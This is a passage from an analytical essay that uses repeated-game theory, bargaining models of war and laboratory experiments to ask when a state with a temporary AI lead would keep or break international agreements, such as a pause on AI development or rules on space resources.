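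Now suppose a follower stays exactly six months behind. Gan's formulas give the following figures, where the last column is how much faster the leader could do AI research than the follower if both had the same compute:

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap | Leader's research speed relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | −5.8 | 5.8 | 1.1 times |
| 6 | 9.9 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 1.3 times |
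| 12 | 29.4 | 9.9 | 19.5 | 1.6 times |
| 15 | 49.3 | 17.8 | 31.5 | 2.1 times |
| 18 | 100.0 | 29.4 | 70.6 | 5.1 times |

The follower stays six months behind throughout, while the gap in capability grows to twelve times its original size. By the end, the leader advances by the size of the original gap in less than a week. Even if the follower had cut its delay to two months by month 18, it would still be 40 points behind, almost seven times the original gap.

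The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions, especially the tenfold increase in research speed. They depend less on how long the whole process takes. If it took three years instead of 18 months, a follower six months behind would finish 60 points behind instead of 71.

The points gap on Epoch's index shows little sign of such widening yet. In Gan's example the gap grows slowly at first, so a small change now would be consistent with a large one later. The acceleration may also be years away. Members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the fully automated coding that starts the process. Gan cites the group's published forecasts of how long it would then take to reach AI that surpasses the top human experts. Their medians range from 9 to 18 months, but they leave a one in ten chance that it takes longer than 3.6 years on the fastest forecast, or 15.5 years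 on the slowest.

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive depends on this acceleration. In Situational Awareness he compared a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. With technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He imagined AI compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. At about ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's lead of 20 to 30.

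But a lead of six months would be worth only about five years of normal military progress. To match the coalition's advantage in that time, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead that short could still matter because, in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. He argued that the stronger systems might shut down an enemy's armed forces by hacking, before the leader had built many new weapons.

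Aschenbrenner and CNAS disagree most on this point. CNAS thinks turning AGI into power takes further work and sometimes fails, while Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligent systems might be enough by themselves. In the example above, the follower reaches 100 six months after the leader. If AI progress has slowed by then, the leader has only those six months to use its advantage. If progress continues at full speed, the leader will already be well past 100 when the follower gets there.

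## Why would a leader that expects to be caught keep its agreements?

A leader that expects its followers to catch up has to weigh what it would gain by breaking an agreement now against what they could do to it later. Game theorists have a standard way to make this comparison for players of equal strength, and with a small change it also fits a leader that nobody can punish yet.

### The condition for equal players

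In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses between cooperating, which here means keeping an agreement, and defecting, which means breaking it. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) scales the payoffs so that each player gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1 + g and the other loses ℓ, so g measures the temptation to cheat.

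Suppose that the game has no known last round, and that a payoff one round later is worth δ times the same payoff today. (Here δ is the discount factor, not the rate of diffusion in Gan's model.) Suppose also that the other player follows a strategy called Grim, which means cooperating until the first defection and then defecting forever. The condition for cooperating follows in four steps:

1. Cooperating in every round earns 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ).
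2. Defecting earns 1 + g in the first round and 0 in every later round, because both players then defect.
3. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g.
4. This is the same as δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

If cheating doubles a player's payoff for one round (g = 1), the player will cooperate only if the next round is worth at least half as much as this one. If cheating quadruples it (g = 3), the next round must be worth at least three quarters as much.

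The discount factor combines patience with the chance that there will be a next round. For example, a government might value next year's gains at 95 percent of this year's and see a 5 percent chance each year that its dealings with the other side will end. Its discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9.

Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, both do best by defecting, however patient they are.

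### A leader that nobody can punish yet

In the standard game, retaliation comes in the next round, but an AI leader might not face any for years. The condition below allows for that delay. It is a simple illustration with invented numbers, not an established result.

Suppose a breach gains the leader g per period. With probability q, the lead is permanent and the gain continues forever. Otherwise, the followers catch up after n periods and retaliate, and the leader loses L per period from then on.

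1. The gains before catch-up are worth g(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) today.
2. After n periods, the leader expects qg − (1 − q)L per period, which is worth δⁿ[qg − (1 − q)L]/(1 − δ) today.
3. The breach doesn't pay if these two amounts add up to zero or less.
4. This is the same as (1 − q)δⁿ ≥ g/(g + L).

With n = 1, q = 0 and L = 1, it becomes the standard condition again.

In the asteroid story, g is the yearly value of the resources the leader could take only by breaking the agreement. For an agreement to pause AI development, g should also account for the danger of restarting a race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar idea in a simple model of two rival blocs. In that model, an agreement is more stable if breaking it first adds little to a bloc's chance of winning the race, and if keeping it greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe.

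If racing is dangerous enough, the leader may hold back for its own sake. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a firm that is ahead eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

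The delay n is the time until the followers can punish the leader for this particular breach. It can be shorter than the time they need to match the leader's best model if they only need adequate spacecraft, or longer if they first have to build factories. Secrecy also lengthens the delay. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can get further ahead before its rival responds.

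L is the difference between how the followers would treat a leader that broke the agreement and one that kept it. And q is the leader's own estimate, which may be far too high.

With g = 1, L = 3 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side of the condition is 0.25. The agreement then holds up to the following catch-up times:

| Leader's estimate of the chance that its lead is permanent | Longest catch-up time at which it keeps the agreement |
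|---|---|
| 0% | 13.2 periods |
| 25% | 10.4 periods |
| 50% | 6.6 periods |
| 70% | 1.7 periods |
| Above 75% | It never keeps it |

If a period is a year, the present American lead is short by this standard. A punishment that starts seven months from now loses only about 6 percent of its weight. A leader that expected to be caught that soon would break the agreement only if it put the chance of a permanent lead above 73 percent. Even with a catch-up time of five years, the figure would be 58 percent. So when leads are short, the leader's patience matters much less than whether it believes it can stay ahead for good. (The condition treats q as fixed, although some breaches would raise it.)

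A leader will rarely know exactly when it will be caught, and this uncertainty makes it more cautious. Suppose the leader is sure that the followers will catch up eventually, with the same chance in every period. The agreement then holds as long as the average wait is no more than 27 periods, about twice the limit for a known date. The leader loses more if the followers catch up early than it gains if they are late by the same amount, because later periods count for less.

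The limit also depends heavily on the stakes. If the leader gained three times as much from the breach (g = 3), the limit would fall from 13.2 periods to 6.6, even for a leader certain of being caught. Nobody has measured g or L for any real AI agreement, so these numbers are useful for seeing which considerations matter most, but not for predicting what a government would do.

### Would the followers really make the leader pay?

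The calculation assumes that the followers remember the breach and want to retaliate, that the agreement still matters to both sides when they catch up, and that the leader cares about what happens then.

When a breach is open, the safest of these assumptions is that followers will remember it. A government that lost its access to the asteroids would hardly forget within ten years. But a leader can break an agreement in secret, or in a way that is open to dispute. Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), describes how the United States got around the rules of GATT, the main trade agreement of the time. It persuaded other countries to limit their exports "voluntarily" instead of imposing import quotas, which would have openly violated the agreement. A leader in AI could similarly claim that its mining zones are only safety zones, or that its new training run falls outside the definition in a pause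 agreement. Some followers might accept the claim and so have less reason to punish the leader later.

Retaliation by the followers is less certain. Retaliating also harms the country that does it, and each victim may hope that another will do it instead. Keohane notes that GATT's members had used its provisions for retaliation only once, without success. This problem would be smaller if the AI leader had a single powerful rival, since the rival could not leave retaliation to another country. But the rival might still prefer a new agreement to prolonged retaliation, especially if the old one had been good for both sides. If the followers retaliated for ten periods and then returned to the agreement, the limit in the example would fall from 13.2 periods to 10.3. If they retaliated for only five, it would fall to 7.6.

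Retaliation also deters the leader only if the leader expects to be treated better for complying. It may suspect that the followers will ignore the agreement once they are strong enough, whatever it does now. If it thinks there is an even chance of this, L is effectively halved, and the limit falls to 8.7 periods. Followers who want the leader to keep its word therefore have to convince it both that they would punish a breach and that they would honour the agreement if it complied.

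The weakest assumption in the asteroid story is that the agreement will still matter. Forethought points out that only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that seized the rest of the solar system could end up with more than 99.9 percent of all resources. L would then be small compared with g, however good the followers' spacecraft became. The problem is much smaller if the benefits arrive gradually and each year's benefit depends on the other side's continued cooperation. Gan suggests that repeatedly renewing an AI agreement could make it easier to sustain because future cooperation would count for more in each side's present decisions, though Gan's model doesn't cover repeated renewals.

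Finally, the officials who decide whether to break an agreement may have left office by the time the followers catch up. Suppose a president cares only about the years in power and expects a 20 percent chance of losing office each year. The president's discount factor then can't be higher than 0.8, and the agreement holds only if the followers need no more than 6.2 years to catch up. A fixed departure date is worse for the agreement, because a president who will leave in three years, and doesn't care what happens afterwards, has nothing to fear from a punishment in year five, however severe.

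Real leaders usually care somewhat about their country, their party and their place in history. Armed forces and ministries also plan decades ahead. But these institutions can restrain a leader only if they have a say in the decision to breach an agreement, and a small group could make decisions about secret AI projects without them. If the lead lasted less than a year, most governments could expect to face the consequences of a breach themselves.

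### What a breach could cost before anyone catches up

A leader may also have reasons to keep its word besides avoiding punishment for the breach itself. Direct sanctions for breaking international law are uncommon, so the case for complying often depends on a vague estimate of the damage to a state's reputation, according to the law journal article *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (2011).

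Keohane gives the most detailed account of how that damage works. He calls a government's interest in one issue, considered apart from others, its "myopic self-interest". His example is a government whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want protection from imports. Quotas would serve its myopic self-interest, but they would break the trade rules, and other countries might then be less willing to buy its semiconductors. The government may therefore obey a rule that it would break if nothing else were at stake.

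Even if nobody retaliates over semiconductors, a state that breaks the rules gives other governments reason to trust it less. They may refuse its next proposal or demand more in return for accepting it. This harm falls on the state that broke the rules, whereas most of the harm from weakening the rules falls on others.

Keohane cites the legal scholar Philip Heymann's qualification that concern for reputation restrains a state only when its actions aren't secret and others can still retaliate effectively. Followers that have fallen far behind a dominant AI leader may be unable to retaliate militarily, but they can still refuse to sell it things it needs, such as Taiwan's chips or ASML's chip-making machines.

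In the example with g = 1 and L = 3, if lost deals reduce the leader's payoff by 0.5 per period from the moment of the breach, its net gain is only 0.5. It then keeps the agreement when catch-up takes up to 18.5 periods, rather than 13.2, and it keeps short-lived agreements even if it sees up to an 85 percent chance that its lead is permanent. If it loses as much from the lost deals as it gains from the breach, breaching is never worthwhile, even for a permanent leader. Reputation can therefore restrain a leader even when the fear of being caught would not. But this effect would fade if AI and robots made the leader self-sufficient.

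### Rules as insurance

A leader that expects to lose its advantage may want rules in place that will protect it afterwards. *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000) makes a version of this argument, based on the settlements that followed major wars. The strongest state after a war can dominate the others, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or accept limits on its power in exchange for a lasting order that suits it. The last option gives up some short-term gains for longer-term ones.

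Ikenberry compares the most developed orders of this kind to constitutions, which limit what the winner of an election can do to the losers. The losers accept defeat more easily because they haven't lost everything, and the winners know they may lose next time. A state that leads in AI but expects its rivals to catch up is in a similar position to the winners. If it keeps the rule against taking asteroids while it could safely break it, the rule is more likely to protect it when its rivals have their own fleets.

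The followers may be less interested in such an arrangement. Ikenberry calls it a puzzle that weaker states bind themselves to a dominant one when they could get a better deal by waiting for it to decline. Followers who expect to catch up in a year have an especially good reason to wait. This makes the insurance argument more convincing for existing agreements than for new ones. Once the followers have signed, the leader only has to avoid giving them an excuse to leave.

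Insurance is also worth little if the followers can ignore the rules once they are strong. It works best if they become about as strong as the former leader, because each side can then punish the other and the standard condition applies to both. If a follower gained a large lead of its own, the former leader would have to hope that the new leader reasoned the same way. Ikenberry thinks binding institutions hold much better between democracies, whose partners have more reason to trust their commitments, but the two main competitors in AI are not both democracies.

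### Would excluding others set a dangerous precedent?

In the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson considers a different reason for restraint. He imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of an economy where larger blocs grow faster than smaller ones. Any 51 of them could trade only among themselves and leave the other 49 economically irrelevant. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and the process could continue. Someone who joins the first bloc therefore has only about an even chance of winning the next round. People who foresee this might prefer an arrangement in which nobody excludes anybody.

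Davidson thinks the objection could fail in four ways. Members of the bloc might take the risk, as people who stage coups do. They might use AI to make binding promises not to split again. They might share an ideology, such as democracy, that a smaller group could not use to justify excluding the rest. Or the bloc might be a single country, whose government could prevent half its economy from breaking away. He finds shared ideology and government power the most convincing.

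As far as internal splits are concerned, the last point makes the argument much weaker for a single leading state. But a temporary leader faces a risk over time like the one in Davidson's example. If it uses its lead to shut others out of space, a follower that later pulls ahead can cite this to justify doing the same to the former leader.

Keohane was sceptical of arguments from precedent, which he called "a weak reed to lean on". A state that breaks a rule gets the whole benefit, while the damage to the rule is spread over everyone. This objection is strong if an agreement has 150 members and the offender is a small one, but much weaker if only two or three states can reach the asteroids, because each would bear a large part of the damage. Even so, a precedent matters only if it changes what the others do, and a ruthless follower would exclude the former leader with or without one.

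### What happens when people play these games?

Laboratory experiments offer the most direct evidence that expected future dealings change behaviour. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had 390 UCLA undergraduates play prisoner's dilemmas anonymously through computers. In half the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die decided after each round whether the same pair would play again. Students earned about $19 on average for an hour, and cheating a partner who cooperated earned them an extra 12.5 or 17.5 cents a round.

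Once the students had some practice, they cooperated about 9 percent of the time in games with only one round, 27 percent when there was a 50 percent chance of another round, and 37 percent when that chance was 75 percent.

To test whether the uncertain ending mattered or only the number of rounds, Dal Bó had other students play games of exactly four rounds, the average length of a game with a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round. In the first round, 35 percent of them cooperated, compared with 46 percent in the games that might continue. In the fourth round, 11 percent did, compared with 35 percent. The difference between the two kinds of game resembles the difference between a president with a fixed departure date and one who might stay in power.

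He also tested the condition δ ≥ g/(1 + g) with two sets of payoffs. Players had a 50 percent chance of another round, so δ was 0.5, below the 0.54 that the first set required for cooperation but above the 0.45 that the second required. Both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds with the first set and 19 percent with the second. Cooperation was more common where the formula allowed it, as predicted, but even there most pairs did not cooperate.

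Dal Bó and Fréchette later pooled the data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities. Each subject played several games with different partners. The table gives the share who cooperated in the first round of a game:

| Game | Condition not met | Condition met |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34% | 51% |
| Seventh | 14% | 49% |
| Fifteenth | 17% | 53% |

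Cooperation varied widely among the set-ups averaged in the right-hand column. In one that met the condition, 86 percent of subjects cooperated by the seventh game. Very few did in another, where a player who cooperated with a cheat lost eight times what mutual cooperation would have brought. The standard condition leaves out this loss (ℓ), yet people clearly worry about it. Governments would have good reason to worry too, since a state that paused its AI development while a rival secretly continued could lose a great deal.

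Subjects also had to learn to cooperate more when another round was more likely. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that, in one version of the game, raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 percent would increase cooperation from 49 to only 62 percent in a subject's first game, but from 20 to 81 percent in the fifteenth. States have long experience of bargaining over trade and weapons, but they may face a decisive AI lead only once, so the weak effect in the first game could be more relevant.

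The experiments offer some support for the assumption that victims retaliate. Most subjects either always defected or used a strategy that punished defection, such as Grim or tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Some used punishments that a purely self-interested player would not always carry out. But punishing a partner costs a student only a few cents, far less than a trade war or a blockade would cost.

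Most of the cooperation seems to have been self-interested. In one of the surveyed studies, the most common motive was to earn the most points in the long run, and generosity in other games didn't predict cooperation where the condition allowed it. This makes students somewhat better stand-ins for governments, which realists also expect to act out of self-interest. There is less evidence about patience. The experimenters varied the chance of another round within a single session, not the number of years until a reward, and the one study that compared patient with impatient people found no difference in how much they cooperated. A government could treat a punishment ten years away quite differently from how a student treats one that might come in the next round.

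Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a situation closer to that of a leader and a follower. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more but added to their risk of a setback at the end. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

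The researchers expected people to behave more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between maximums of 60 and 90 percent. They then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and they tended to choose it less when ahead and more when behind. That is mildly encouraging about leaders, but the effect of being ahead was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. The effect applied to pairs who had both just played Safe. Participants who had just played Unsafe showed no tendency to ease off when they were ahead.

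None of these experiments tested the main difficulty with a temporary leader, which is that its victims can't respond until they catch up. A student who was cheated could retaliate in the next round if there was one, and in the race both players could speed up at any time. A closer test would protect one player from retaliation for a known number of rounds, and would vary that number and the chance that the protection never ends.

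Dal Bó and Fréchette advise giving more weight to comparisons between set-ups than to results that depend on the exact probability of another round, because subjects may not fully believe the probability they are told. This caution applies even more to states. It is more reasonable to expect governments, like students, to cooperate more when they think they will meet again and less when they would gain more by cheating than to conclude that a government has a 53 percent chance of keeping an AI agreement. However, governments can talk to each other, gather intelligence and sign treaties, none of which Dal Bó's students could do.

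## When would the same expectation make the leader break them?

A leader that expects its followers to catch up expects to decline relative to them, and scholars of international relations often treat expected decline as a cause of war. The historian A.J.P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". By this logic, a leader that expects to lose its advantage should break its agreements while it is still ahead.

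### Why the leader might not trust the followers' promises

Taylor's claim leaves a puzzle. War is costly for both sides, so some peaceful deal should leave both better off. A rising state doesn't want anyone to attack it while it is still weak, and it could offer concessions to prevent an attack. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained the failure of such offers as a commitment problem, a situation in which a side cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once its power or incentives change. For an AI leader and a follower, the argument goes as follows:

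1. The leader would stay at peace if it could be sure that the follower would go on treating it well after catching up.
2. The follower would gladly promise this, because it would lose a fight today.
3. Once the follower has caught up, it can demand better terms, and the leader will have to give way because fighting will have become a worse option.
4. Both sides can see this in advance, so the promise is worthless and the leader may prefer to act now.

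In Fearon's account, a declining state can go to war because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. This can happen even if it doesn't fear an attack and neither side misunderstands the other or wants conquest. In 1914, for instance, German and Austrian leaders expected a stronger Russia to push harder in the Balkans, and Russia couldn't credibly promise not to. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself.

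Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism can explain preventive wars, surprise attacks and fights over strategic territory, and that it also appears in models of coups and civil wars. In all of these cases, each side can use its power to lock in a share of future benefits, but doing so destroys some of those benefits. A breach of an AI agreement fits this description if its gains last after the followers catch up, but not if it only brings a few years of extra profit.

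### A shift in power that makes a bargain fail

Suppose a leader and a follower divide benefits worth 1 a year, and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10 today. War would destroy 20 percent of the benefits and give the winner the rest. The leader would win with a probability of 90 percent this year, but only 50 percent from next year on. (The numbers are invented, but the method is Powell's.)

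1. War now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 to the leader and 0.8 to the follower.
2. If the leader received 80 percent of the benefits every year and the follower 20 percent, peace would be worth 8 to the leader and 2 to the follower. Both would prefer this to war.
3. From next year, though, the follower could expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year from fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.2. The leader can count on at most 0.6 a year.
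4. The best offer the leader can believe is therefore everything this year and 0.6 a year afterwards, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 6.4.
5. Since 7.2 is more than 6.4, the leader attacks, although both sides would have been better off with the division in step 2.

Under Powell's general condition, a bargain is bound to fail when the increase in what the follower could secure by fighting is larger than what peace saves by avoiding the destruction. Here the follower could secure 0.8 by fighting today and 4 by fighting next year, which is worth 3.6 after discounting. The increase is 2.8 and peace saves 2, so the bargain fails.

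For the leader to break the agreement, the shift in power has to be both large and fast. If the follower's chance of winning rose only to 38 percent, the leader would accept the deal. It would also accept if the chance rose to 50 percent in four equal yearly steps instead of all at once, because the follower could then let the leader take everything for four years, which would make peace worth about 7.4 to the leader.

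This matters for AI because followers may catch up in jumps, through a new release or a stolen model. But the example concerns each side's chance of winning a fight, and stealing the leader's best model would not immediately double a follower's military strength.

A follower may in turn fear that the leader is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and cannot credibly promise not to use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race for this reason. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. If the leader expects a preventive attack, it has less reason to think that keeping its agreements will keep it safe.

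### When patience favours breaking an agreement

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players find it easier to cooperate because they care more about later punishment. In the example above, patience has the opposite effect. With a discount factor below 0.7, the leader accepts the follower's offer because this year's concession matters most. Above 0.7, it attacks because it cares more about the many years when it would be weaker.

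Some experimental evidence supports this reversal. Tingley studied bargaining in which one side expects its position to improve, and found that making further rounds more likely also made conflict more likely. The more the side that stood to lose from the change valued the future, the more reason it had to fight. Dal Bó's students cooperated more when another round was likely, but in their games neither side's strength changed.

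*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) gives a related reason why giving more weight to the future can favour war. If doing better than an opponent today also means doing better tomorrow, the rewards of winning compound. A peaceful settlement shares out today's benefits but gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. Even two equally strong sides that understand each other perfectly may therefore fight.

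A simple illustration (not their own model) makes the trade-off clearer. Two equal sides share benefits worth 1 a year, and each spends 0.1 a year on weapons, so peace gives each 0.4. A war would destroy half of this year's benefits, but the winner would take everything afterwards and no longer need the weapons:

- This year, a side that fights expects 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.15, which is 0.25 less than it would get in peace.
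- In every later year it expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is 0.1 more than it would get in peace.

At a discount factor of 0.5, the later gains are worth only 0.1 today, and both sides prefer peace. At a factor of 0.9, those gains are worth 0.9 today, far more than the loss. The two sides no longer both prefer peace once the factor rises above about 0.71.

Part of the temptation in this example comes from the cost of staying armed. Powell treats that cost as a separate cause of war, and quotes a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower expected the United States to be able to deter the Soviet Union, but he worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely would either "drive us to war" or produce a dictatorship. He took the argument seriously, but he did not start that war. An AI leader might face a similar cost if it had to outspend its followers,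 guard its laboratories and inspect foreign data centres indefinitely.

Gan applies the insight from Garfinkel and Skaperdas to agreements to pause AI development. A secret advance during a pause may bring little benefit at first but more later, and in Gan's model the parties need monitoring to deter it. The temptation to cheat should be greatest near an intelligence explosion, when a small advance in AI research could speed up the next one.

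### Why the same long shadow makes new terms harder to agree

States have to settle the terms of an agreement before they can enforce it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, combined the two problems in one model. In its basic version, two states each prefer a different one of two possible deals, and both lose something for every day without a deal. They hold out until one gives in, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each can keep or break the deal.

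A longer shadow of the future makes more deals enforceable. It also makes the better deal worth more, because the winner will enjoy it for longer, and it makes waiting less painful. Both states therefore bargain harder. In one of Fearon's examples, with governments that discount the future by 10 percent a year, the expected delay is a year. His formula gives two years if they discount by 5 percent and five years if they discount by 2 percent. (These figures describe the slowest of several possible outcomes, and when states can offer compromises they may settle much sooner.)

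Fearon's main example is the early Cold War. Dulles wrote in June 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He concluded that America's greater potential gave it bargaining power "which should not be cheaply relinquished". So he preferred to pay for the arms race and wait for the Soviets to concede.

An AI leader could reason like Dulles if it thought its lead would grow. But if it expects the followers to catch up, it should expect its bargaining position to weaken and want to settle quickly, whereas the followers have reason to wait. This gives the leader another motive for breaking an existing agreement, since it may want to force the followers to negotiate new terms while it is still strong. A breach could serve as a threat as well as a way of taking something.

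Fearon's model also suggests that a state that gets the worse side of a deal has more reason to break it, especially if it would lose little from having no deal at all. An agreement that treats both sides equally when they sign may look like a bad deal to a state that has since pulled far ahead. But if the leader insists on terms that reflect its temporary strength, the followers will want to rewrite them after catching up.

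He also cautions that states' good record of keeping agreements may show only that they avoided the hard cases, since governments rarely negotiate seriously over agreements they expect to be unenforceable. A pause in AI development while one state was far ahead could be a very hard case.

### Breaches that could make the lead permanent

The preventive argument is most dangerous when a breach could stop the followers from ever catching up. The leader could sabotage their data centres despite an agreement not to attack them. It could seize irreplaceable resources, such as the richest asteroids. Or it could secretly break a pause and race to build systems capable of disabling the followers' AI programmes. Each would make a temporary advantage last longer, perhaps indefinitely.

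This changes the condition for keeping an agreement, (1 − q)δⁿ ≥ g/(g + L). Here g is the yearly gain from the breach, L is the yearly loss once the followers retaliate, n is the number of years until they can, and q is the chance that they never will. The earlier examples treated q as the same whatever the leader did, but the condition depends on the leader's estimate of q after a breach.

With g = 1, L = 3, a discount factor of 0.9 and five years until catch-up, the right-hand side is 0.25. Suppose the leader sees only a 10 percent chance that its lead will last if it does nothing to protect it. If a breach left that chance unchanged, the left-hand side would be 0.53 and the leader would keep the agreement. If the breach were sabotage that raised the chance to 65 percent, the left-hand side would fall to 0.21 and the leader would break the agreement. In the second case, someone who knew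 only that the leader expected rivals to catch up would wrongly predict that it would keep the agreement.

A permanent lead could also be worth more each year than the temporary gains. If it is worth D per year, the leader keeps the agreement as long as g(1 − δⁿ) + δⁿ[qD − (1 − q)L] is zero or less. The table gives the highest q after a breach at which that is true:

| Yearly value of a permanent lead | Catch-up in 1 year | In 5 years | In 10 years |
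|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the temporary gain) | 72% | 58% | 28% |
| 3 | 48% | 38% | 19% |
| 9 | 24% | 19% | 9% |

A leader that valued permanent dominance at nine times the temporary gain would break the agreement if it had about a one in four chance of success, even with followers only a year behind. A short lead therefore restrains the leader much less if it can use that year to end the competition.

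Breaking an agreement can benefit the leader even if it only delays the followers. With q at zero, the leader in this example keeps its agreements if the followers will catch up within about 13 years. If they are five years behind and sabotage would put them 15 years behind, breaking the agreements becomes worthwhile, provided they can't retaliate sooner. The leader might also be able to repeat the sabotage before they recover.

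How much a real breach would raise q is very uncertain. In the RAND simulations, a much longer head start made extreme income gaps only somewhat more common. A breach that just lengthens the head start might therefore improve the leader's odds only moderately, while one that disables the followers' research could improve them much more.

The prospect of future dealings gives a side no reason to keep an agreement if it can eliminate the other side with one successful blow. Fearon (1995) compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can threaten to retaliate after being killed, however long they expect to live in the same town. Fearon doubts that such pure cases are common between states. European leaders in July 1914 thought there were large advantages to striking first, yet they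 had been living at peace with the same weapons. Large first-strike advantages more plausibly reduce the number of deals that both sides would keep, making other disputes harder to settle peacefully.

### How uncertainty about the lead affects the decision

Not knowing when the followers will catch up can make a leader more careful, as the previous section showed. Not knowing whether a breach would work can do the same if the leader can wait, because it may learn in the meantime that its lead is growing without a breach or that the followers have hidden defences.

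Waiting is much less attractive if the opportunity might disappear. Suppose a breach is worth 10 to the leader today, but there is a 30 percent chance that the followers will be safe from it in a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same opportunity next year is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3. The leader should wait only if the expected benefit of avoiding a mistake is more than 3.7. A leader that suspects its followers of hiding progress may think the chance of losing the opportunity is higher than 30 percent.

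AI may make such suspicions unusually common. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that states can count planes and missiles but have no comparable way of measuring AI capability. Two states could each believe it would win a conflict. They could also fear a sudden change in the balance of power and become quick to act in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

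Sharing information would help, but states have reasons not to. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty. As Fearon explains, Japan could not prove its strength without revealing plans it needed for a successful attack. An AI developer has a similar problem, because demonstrating a secret model may show its rivals what is possible and how to defend against it.

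### Could the followers stop the leader in time?

The condition assumes that followers can't punish the leader until they catch up, but they might respond to the most threatening breaches much earlier. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, for example by cyberattack. The threat alone might stop the attempt.

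Rivals would have a reason to carry out the threat whether or not they thought the leader could control its AI. As AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains, a state that kept control of a superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security, and one that lost control could endanger everybody. The rivals also wouldn't need equally good AI, only a way to damage data centres, power supplies or networks. If MAIM worked, it would cut n to almost nothing for an open bid for dominance and make the bid much less likely to succeed.

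The main criticism is that sabotage might start the war it is supposed to prevent, or become impossible when it is most needed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise both objections. A leader could hide or strengthen its data centres, and its AI might become good enough to defeat attacks that would have worked a year earlier. A follower that expected this would have to attack early, on weaker evidence. If AI progress became very fast, the follower might not notice the leader's advance until it was too late.

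*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. It says capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so the task is to find measures that make such threats stabilising. This is a good argument for preparing for sabotage, but it doesn't show that sabotage would work. The leader could also use the same reasoning to justify attacking a follower that was about to overtake it. MAIM therefore restrains a temporary leader only if the followers can sabotage it for about as long as it is tempted to break its agreements.

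### Costs, risks and alternatives to a breach

A preventive attack also makes sense only if war would destroy a small enough share of the benefits. In the numerical example, war destroyed 20 percent. If it destroyed more than about 26 percent, the leader would accept the follower's offer, even with the same sudden shift in power. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that. The argument for a preventive breach is therefore much weaker for an open attack on a nuclear power than for quiet sabotage or a secret training run, as long as these don't escalate.

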